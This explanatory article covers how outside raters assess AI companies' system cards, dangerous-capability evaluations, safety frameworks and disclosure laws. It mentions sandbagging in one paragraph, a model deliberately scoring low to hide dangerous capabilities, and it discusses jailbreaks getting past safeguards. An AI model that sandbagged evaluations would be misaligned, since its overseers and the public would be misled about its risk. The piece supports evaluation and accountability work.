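# How outside watchdogs judge AI companies' system cards as evidence of safety

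## What a system card contains and what would justify a release

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model, describing how the company tested the model, the safeguards around it and its known limitations. Some companies call it a model card or model report. For the most capable models, the card includes results from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Companies cite those results as grounds for calling a release safe, and the card is most outsiders' main evidence for judging that claim.

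*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for the chemical and biological part of system cards, and its checklist gives a fair idea of what a full card would contain. The card would explain which threat a test bears on, how many questions the test has, and who or what graded the answers. It would identify the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing, give scores with their uncertainty, compare them with human scores, and connect all this to a conclusion about risk. Real cards vary widely, and many leave out basic details of method. For its o3 card, for instance, OpenAI used a published benchmark on laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. The change probably improved the test, but readers can't compare the score with anyone else's unless OpenAI documents the change well.

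The STREAM standard covers only the quality of reporting. A card could meet every item on the checklist and still describe a weak test, or contain a wrong conclusion from a good test.

### System cards, safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. It applies to every model the company builds, whereas a system card describes one. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven companies stated an intention to draw out a model's full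 ability when testing it.

Most of the thresholds are defined in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test measures this directly, so someone at the company has to decide which test scores would amount to it. Much of the argument about system cards is about that decision.

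A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system in a particular use poses acceptable risk. The company writes it for whoever must approve the release, which might be its own executives or a regulator. Frameworks and system cards have a wider audience of officials, researchers, customers and outside raters. A reader could in principle assemble a safety case from the rule in the framework and the results in the card, but only if the reasoning that connects them is also written down. McCaslin and colleagues found that many cards include too little about how the results informed the company's judgment.

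### From a test result to a release decision

A deployment decision is the company's decision to release a model, or use it internally, under stated conditions. To justify this decision from test results, a company needs all of the following.

1. **A described path to harm.** This is the threat model: who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and where they would get stuck without the model. The extra ability that the model gives them is its uplift.
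2. **A test that bears on that path.** If would-be attackers usually fail at the laboratory bench, a quiz on textbook biology is weak evidence either way.
3. **A threshold set beforehand.** The STREAM checklist includes the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also includes the findings that would falsify the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered them in advance.
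4. **A result obtained with good elicitation.** Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, by giving it tools, prompting it well, allowing repeated attempts or removing its trained refusals. Attackers will make that effort too, so a lazy test understates what they would get.
5. **A reason why the risk is acceptable.** The reason can rest on the result itself or on the safeguards, meaning the measures that block misuse or theft of the model.
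6. **A named decision-maker.** Someone has to have the authority to refuse, and enough time to read the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often run and review these tests under intense time pressure, and they would have the card state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment.

A test score means little on its own. For example, a company might give a new model 100 written questions on virology, report a score of 60%, and conclude that the model poses no serious biological risk.

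A score of 60% on a test of only 100 questions has a sampling error of roughly ten points either way. The score could also understate what the model can do. If the testers left the model's refusals switched on and it declined to answer 30 questions, it got 60 right out of the 70 it tried, which is 86%. A user who found a way around the refusals would then have a more capable model than the card described. Readers also need human scores on the same questions, because 60% is better than specialists if practising virologists average 40%, but well below them if they average 85%. Even a model that beats specialists on the test may be of little use to a novice who cannot keep a cell culture alive.

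Suppose instead that the testers removed the refusals and 60% is the model's real best. One company wrote down before testing that it would treat any score under 75% as ruling out serious help to novices, because in an earlier trial, novices using models that scored below that level did no better at lab work than novices with a search engine. That company has an argument for release, which may be wrong, but outsiders can see which evidence to challenge. A second company had set its line at 50%, based on different evidence about novices, so the same score obliges it to add safeguards or hold the model back. A third company chose its line after seeing the score, so its test could hardly have counted against release.

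### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

The six requirements don't specify what kind of reason a company must give. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. Safety cases about misuse rely mainly on two of them.

The inability argument is that the model cannot do the harm, or cannot help enough to matter, because it failed a relevant test. A low score supports this argument only if the test task is one that an attacker really needs to do and is no harder than the real thing. The model must also have failed despite the testers' best efforts to get it to succeed, and the failure has to last, since users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. A high score doesn't prove that the model can do the harm, because it may lack another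 necessary skill, but the test no longer offers reassurance.

Stelling and colleagues also mention that an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A model that underperforms on purpose gets the same low score as one that lacks the skill, so the inability argument needs some reason to think the model was not sandbagging.

The safeguard argument, also called a control argument, accepts that the model may be capable of the harm and claims that mitigations prevent it. Typical safeguards are classifiers that block dangerous outputs, monitoring of accounts, and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The relevant evidence is how long skilled people took to get past the classifiers, what they obtained when they did, and which thieves the security could keep out, rather than the model's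 virology scores. Weight security matters because a thief can run the model on his own machines without the classifiers. Anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights can do the same, and the company cannot recall the copies.

Mixing the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability with the argument that its safeguards work causes problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work on companies that report results only from models with safeguards already applied, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Such a test can be decent evidence about the safeguards, but it is nearly useless as evidence of inability because a refusal and a failure both count as a wrong answer.

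The remaining kind of argument, the alignment argument, is that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. It applies mainly to harm that a model might start by itself.

### What the law requires companies to publish

Three American states have passed nearly the same disclosure rule. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, came first. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. On the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, such a company must publish a framework describing how it defines its thresholds and how it reviews test results and safeguards as part of a decision to deploy. With each new model it must also publish summaries of four things:

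- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took to fulfil its framework

A system card containing this information satisfies the law. A "catastrophic" risk here is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

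The list does not include a reason for the release. A company could summarise its tests, give the scores, name its outside evaluators and describe its procedure without explaining why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. But the law also obliges large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company whose framework promises to publish its reasoning has arguably bound itself to do so. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI as promising that published information will include "our reasoning for the deployment decision". The legal force of such a promise is uncertain. Fines for violating a framework run up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

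The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may make redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. Companies send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

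The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four summaries and also accepts a system card. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. That is close to true, but New York requires the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", and California's text lacks those words. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

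Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires companies to provide the four summaries in machine-readable form. From 2028 they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state had required this when the governor signed the bill in July 2026. The auditor may read unredacted documents, a real gain over what the public sees. But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and disclosure section, so an auditor can confirm that a company published its summaries and followed its own policy without judging whether the policy was good enough or the release was safe.

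The European Union's Code of Practice has a rule for deciding whether to proceed with a model, and none of the three state laws has a comparable one. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 4, which the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces, a company that signs must specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model's risks meet them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. Having run tests would therefore not be enough to justify going ahead.

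The public has a weaker claim than the regulator to see a company's reasons for accepting a model's risks. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, called these reports "basically system cards". The public gets a summary. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the requirement that it include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, wording that does not mention those reasons. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must publish a summary only when this is necessary to reduce risks, and models that are "similarly safe or safer" than existing ones are exempt.

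### The three outside raters

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, created AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, and AI Safety Claims Analysis, a site about the companies' evaluations of dangerous capabilities. On that site, he examines whether a company's published results support its conclusions about a model's risk.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its staff examine what a company has committed to in writing before any particular model is ready. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies this way on 65 criteria.

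The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades whole companies on a broad range of evidence, including system cards and frameworks. One sheet by the Future of Life Institute (2025) compares eight companies' governance arrangements with the EU Code's measures on release decisions and assigned responsibility.

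## Checking whether the results support the safety claim

When Zach Stein-Perlman reads a system card, he looks for the company's claim about how dangerous the model is, then for the test results behind it, and then asks what results would have changed the company's mind. He usually can't find an answer to the last question, and without one, a reader can't tell whether the company based its conclusion on the results or would have reached it anyway. This check covers only part of what a justified release requires, mainly the link between a score and a threshold, but anyone with the card can repeat it.

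Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, covered seven companies and weighted its criteria by their importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. The highest score for capability testing was 44%, and no company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its model weights and code from the most capable attackers. Stein-Perlman said the scores and weights were largely judgment calls and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When he announced a redesign in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. He thought the numbers were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

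His other site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, is more useful here. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman summarised what he had found in the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newer models have since replaced the ones he discussed.

### Biology and hacking claims in spring 2025

In the system card for o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but that o3 remained below the High threshold. The card has four biology tests. OpenAI said scores were approaching saturation on one, a set of long-form questions about making a biological weapon, meaning the test was becoming too easy to tell strong models apart. OpenAI gave human scores for the other three.

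| Test | Human scores | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 40% average | 59% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, open-ended | 42% median expert, 54% expert consensus | Below both, except that one version beat the median |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% expert consensus | Between the two |

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed experts on these three tests. That is too strong for the protocol test, where the only version to beat the median expert could browse the web and had no trained refusals. Two of the tests also had a consensus score, which no version reached on either test. OpenAI could have used this to argue, for instance, that a novice needs help at the level of several experts pooling their knowledge, and that o3 wasn't there yet. It didn't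 make that argument or any other, and it didn't say which human score mattered, so readers have to guess whether a model that beat both consensus scores would have counted as High.

The virology result was also less reassuring than it looked. On OpenAI's multiple-choice version of the test, o3 and the earlier o1 model both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that SecureBio, the biosecurity group that wrote the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a real improvement that OpenAI's format hid. Expert virologists score about 22% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI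 could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 card came out.

Google DeepMind did give a reason for clearing Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that the model does not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" on the way to a weapon. That at least describes something a dangerous model would do and this one doesn't. The evidence for it came from experts who assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions, and Google published no details of their assessments. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. By Google's own account, the logic of those tests is that a model that can't answer the questions is less likely to cause severe harm. Gemini mostly could answer them. When Reed and colleagues looked up the missing expert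 scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (One of the six comparisons is unfair to the humans, who took the harder format of the virology test.)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or similar weapon, so it released that model with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. It released Sonnet 4 without them because it judged that the model remained below the thresholds of concern. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic printed thresholds beside many of its tests, but it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its decisions.

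Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd. One of them, which also puzzled Ho and Berg, was for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't give the range.

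Anthropic also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but both could still be dangerous. When it evaluated an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one set of biology questions had become too saturated to rule anything out. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same set, without mentioning its earlier view.

OpenAI wrote that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. With twelve attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of them. Deep Research, the web-browsing agent described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), scored 70% without using the internet, and OpenAI had cleared that too. OpenAI never said what score would be sufficient. Perhaps 90% would have been, or perhaps no score on this test would have changed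 the verdict. OpenAI's other reason was better. It said o3 couldn't complete realistic simulated network attacks unless testers gave it code that solved them. If o3 had completed them without that code, it is easy to imagine OpenAI reaching a different verdict.

### How hard the testers tried

Even a well-explained threshold is of little use if the test understates what the model can do. Stein-Perlman's best-known example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had previously measured 0.51 for that predecessor. The difference between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

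Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that weaker elicitation explained most of the gap, but he conceded that METR's reporting was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. The gap between 0.51 and 0.21 is therefore good evidence that the two set-ups differed a lot in some way, but weaker evidence of what the difference was.

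Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for a model on its AI research test, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72 (Google gives 0.73 in the card).

A simple example shows how the number of attempts can matter this much. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.85^8, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one success is about 73%. This is an illustration, not DeepMind's calculation, since RE-Bench averages graded scores rather than counting successes. Real attempts are also not independent, because the same error, such as misreading the task, may well recur on every try.

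The right number depends on what the user can do with several answers. Someone speeding up a program can run eight versions and keep the fastest, but someone trying to grow a virus can't easily tell which of eight protocols is correct, and each failure may waste weeks. Stein-Perlman made his argument about AI research tasks, where it is strongest. Anthropic had once accepted similar reasoning. It planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because somebody could probably improve such a model with little effort.

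In the most extreme case, Meta gave its models a set of hacking tests, got low scores, and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers reran the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In its next round of tests, Meta kept the same method and listed the lack of these techniques as a limitation.

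Stein-Perlman's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) accepts weak elicitation where a company leaves a large enough safety margin, but warns that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. Google says it has such a margin because it compares results with internal alert thresholds set well below the level it considers dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. But Google didn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is wide enough to cover an error like the one on its AI research test, where the second score was almost five times the first.

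Company practice has since changed, at least in places. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers credited Anthropic's tests of autonomous AI research with strong elicitation.

### When safety rests on safeguards

Within about three months of the Opus 4 release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now claimed that safeguards would stop extremists from using those capabilities. Stein-Perlman looked separately at the evidence on blocking misuse through a company's own service and on preventing theft of the model weights.

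Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic did reasonably well at blocking misuse. Both outlined how their classifiers worked and published decent evidence that they were hard to defeat, though he didn't consider this a complete safety case. Google DeepMind published almost nothing, and its report didn't even specify that it used classifiers to block harmful outputs. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without describing them. It also said its model refused almost all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman reported that the model answered direct questions about making sarin. He allowed that xAI might have chosen narrow filters on purpose, and that they might still work where they applied.

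He was harsher about security against theft of the model weights. He judged it on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, and thought level 3 was appropriate for the models of the time, since criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Protection against states would require level 5.

- **Google DeepMind** claimed level 2, which he found entirely believable and inadequate.
- **Anthropic** claimed protection against organised cybercriminals and corporate spies. But its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman objected that an outsider can often hack an insider, so the exception lets in more people than it seems to. Anthropic had added it shortly before the standard took effect, presumably, he thought, because it couldn't meet the old version.
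- **OpenAI** said it had sufficiently minimised the risk, without naming the attackers it could keep out.
- **xAI** said its security would stop a motivated attacker who was not a state. He considered this very implausible, and xAI offered no justification.

Stein-Perlman's comment that OpenAI said nothing substantive about security needs some qualification. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. But the list doesn't show whether these measures would stop a competent criminal group.

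Evidence about safeguards is also easier to interpret alongside a test of the model without them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that companies and outside evaluators often test models either before or after applying safeguards, and rarely both. Readers need both tests to judge whether the safeguards work and what the model could do if a jailbreak got past them. OpenAI reported some results of both kinds for o3. It said that the version without refusals could put together information on every stage of making a biological threat, while the versions it was preparing to launch consistently refused to help with operational planning.

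### Missing details and missing reasons

Some of these complaints are about information that a company left out, and others are about reasoning that it may never have done. Reed and colleagues help to separate the two by comparing the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports with the STREAM checklist, which has 28 criteria, not all of which apply to every test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19. These were three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

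Outsiders can sometimes fill gaps in a company's reporting. Google left out expert scores, for example, and Reed and colleagues found them in published papers. But outsiders can't find out what result would have led Google to call Gemini dangerous unless Google states it. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion. The o3 card documents its protocol test fairly well, including the 19 scientists who supplied the human scores, but still doesn't explain how the score affects the card's conclusion.

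*From Claim to Check* (2026) audited 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and found that outsiders could still directly verify only 21% of the claims from the information released with them.

Ho and Berg looked at biological risk tests across eight companies. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any. Among the other four, publicly described question-and-answer tests were the most common kind, and nearly all of these had saturated. Ho and Berg had little beyond the companies' own statements to rely on for most of the other tests.

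Ho and Berg disagree with Stein-Perlman about what the high scores mean. He thought o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities. They think a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because written tests don't measure practical lab skills or access to a laboratory, which sceptics regard as the real obstacles for an amateur. They conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons. But because the tests can't rule this out, Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4.

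If they are right, OpenAI may well have been correct that o3 fell short of the High threshold. But it hadn't shown this, and it could have responded to the uncertainty as Anthropic did, by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did apply some safeguards against biological misuse to o3, though its framework didn't require them.

### How well the critique holds up

Stein-Perlman himself wrote in the June 2025 post that he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If so, a better-argued card would mainly give outsiders a clearer account of decisions that companies make for other reasons. Opus 4, then a recent model, is a counterexample. Anthropic tested it, found that it could no longer rule out the danger, and added costly safeguards. One case doesn't settle the matter, but it is evidence that the tests aren't only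 for show.

A reader of the post asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. There was no agreed standard, and Stein-Perlman's earlier review, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, didn't supply one. In it he admitted that he hadn't worked out which tests were good and had relied on companies' reports without examining particular tasks. This weakens the complaint about elicitation, which requires some idea of how much effort is enough. Another reader defended high thresholds, arguing that models look better on the tests than they would in real work because the tests don't require long memory or continuous learning. Neither objection defeats the demand that a company state what would change its mind, since the company can choose its own standard and only has to publish it.

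The companies may also have sound reasons that they keep private. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so it may have had an answer for o3 that it left out of the card. Publishing details of biological tests can help attackers, and Ho and Berg accept that this explains some of the omissions. They don't think it explains all of them, because companies also omit harmless facts, such as the range of a scoring scale. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show sensitive details to an independent body and print its statement in the card. SecureBio has published results for unreleased OpenAI models next to the scores of human experts, so outside testers can evidently report such comparisons.

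A company also has reasons to use judgment that it can't easily turn into a rule. Reed and colleagues accept that, while the science is young, weighing all the evidence together may be better than using a fixed cut-off. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and the company could revise that set later.

Finally, Stein-Perlman described his examples about elicitation as cherry-picked and said that systematic analysis was impossible with public information alone. These examples show that large errors happen, but not how often. His complaint about missing explanations has a firmer basis, because he went through the biology and hacking claims of all three companies and found the explanation inadequate in all six cases. He was least critical of Google DeepMind's hacking results, which he thought were low enough to suggest safety, but even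 there he couldn't find what would have changed the company's conclusion.

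## Checking whether the decision rule was fixed beforehand

System cards rarely let readers tell whether a company chose its passing score before or after seeing the results. Readers can check the safety framework the company published earlier for a rule that the results could have broken, though it may not contain one. SaferAI scores these frameworks, and much of its scoring concerns such rules.

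Its first ratings had a wider scope. Chow (2024) reported them on 2 October 2024 and named xAI the worst performer. They covered every public document, including system cards and research papers. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a later edition, SaferAI was scoring frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change:

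- A framework is a formal commitment, whereas a card or paper may only record what a company did once. Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022, for example, but outsiders can't tell whether it kept this up.
- Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour the large ones.
- Cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

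These are good reasons, but the change means readers can no longer tell from a high SaferAI score whether the company tested its latest model well, or at all.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The 65 criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each heading counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within it have different weights. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the commitment is exemplary, with intermediate scores of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, two more reviewed it, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

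Anthropic's overall score is the plain average of its four headings: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, or 34%.

One of SaferAI's criteria directly covers whether the company has defined how it makes go/no-go decisions. Under the July 2025 weights, which appear in a Future of Life Institute sheet, this criterion is a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of governance, which is a quarter of the total. It therefore counts for about 1.6% of the total, so a company with no release procedure would lose less than two points. SaferAI assesses decision rules mostly through its criteria on risk tolerance and thresholds.

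### Deriving a threshold from a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as the probability and severity of a harm. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that every company with a capability threshold already has a risk tolerance, whether or not it realises this. The post describes a typical argument about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are good enough. One person has in mind a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of it at about 5% and finds that acceptable. The expected toll is then at least 50,000 deaths, and no test of the model can settle whether to accept it. The two people disagree about risk tolerance, but a capability threshold alone doesn't make that clear.

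SaferAI wants the company to state its risk tolerance first, then use it to derive pairs that each match a capability level with the level of control it requires. SaferAI's post gives the example of ASL-3 capabilities paired with "security level 4", presumably on the RAND scale. The post doesn't derive this pair, but a derivation with invented numbers could go as follows.

1. The company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone steals its model and uses it to kill more than 1,000 people.
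2. Its analysts estimate that if thieves get hold of a model that scores above 75% on a certain virology test, the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100.
3. The yearly chance of theft must therefore be no more than 1 in 100, because 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.
4. The company's security experts judge that level 4 achieves this. The rule is then that any model scoring above 75% needs level 4 security.

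SaferAI calls the test score a key risk indicator and the security level a key control indicator. If a later model made an attack after theft ten times more likely, theft would have to become ten times less likely, and level 4 might no longer be enough. A reader of the system card could check the score and the security level against the rule, or dispute the estimate in step 2.

That estimate would be rough. SaferAI replies that the nuclear industry's first risk estimates were poor too, and that producing them pushed experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside criticism. This seems like a good argument for starting, but it doesn't make the present numbers reliable. SaferAI's own researchers are among those who describe how much is unsettled in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out an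 agenda of open questions.

### What twelve companies have committed to

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identifying risks | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
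| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

The last row belongs to an imaginary company that adopts the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion.

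Some of these scores, which come from the revised paper, are for policies that have since been replaced. The Future of Life Institute lists new or revised frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in April 2026, and dates SaferAI's latest ratings update to July 2026. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks still dated from 2025.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but neither OpenAI nor any other company says what probability of such harm it would accept.

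Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. OpenAI has one of the few such thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company commits to a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Google DeepMind came closest to specifying both a threshold and a matching control. It ties capability levels to RAND security levels and gives some reasons for the match. It scored 50% for justifying its pairs, while nine companies scored 10% or less.

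Companies do better on procedure. Six scored 75% on go/no-go protocols, with clear accounts of who decides and on what basis. But a company can set its procedure in advance and still leave the decision open. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without the group.

European rules now require more than most frameworks offered. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU Code requires criteria for acceptable risk to be "clear and measurable" and to include safety margins. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can demand documents to do so. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, doubts that access to documents is enough. Companies still choose what "safe" means, what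 counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and she argues that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions.

### Rules that can move

METR lists conditions for halting development among the elements that safety frameworks have in common. SaferAI rated how firmly companies commit to a halt when they can't meet the required controls, and gave none more than 50%. These commitments often use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". xAI, for instance, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI gave this 50%, which looks generous because OpenAI got the same score for committing to halt further development at its critical thresholds.

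Several companies also tie their rules to what competitors do. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might not cross it if a rival's model could already enable the same scenario. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead with weaker protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the overall risk. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework.

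The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a good argument for such clauses, which is that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company while a careless one proceeds anyway. But if each company measures itself against the others, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them. System cards also become harder to judge, since a company could block a release in March and allow it in June with the same test score, because of something a rival did in May. A company could reduce this problem by stating in advance which rival models count and how it will compare them.

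Companies can also rewrite the rule. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set its threshold for AI research at a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" and gives no multiple. xAI's case is more troubling. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests, and the final framework in August 2025 no longer included those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that the test results caused the removal, and xAI may have had a better reason. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company corrected its rule or weakened it.

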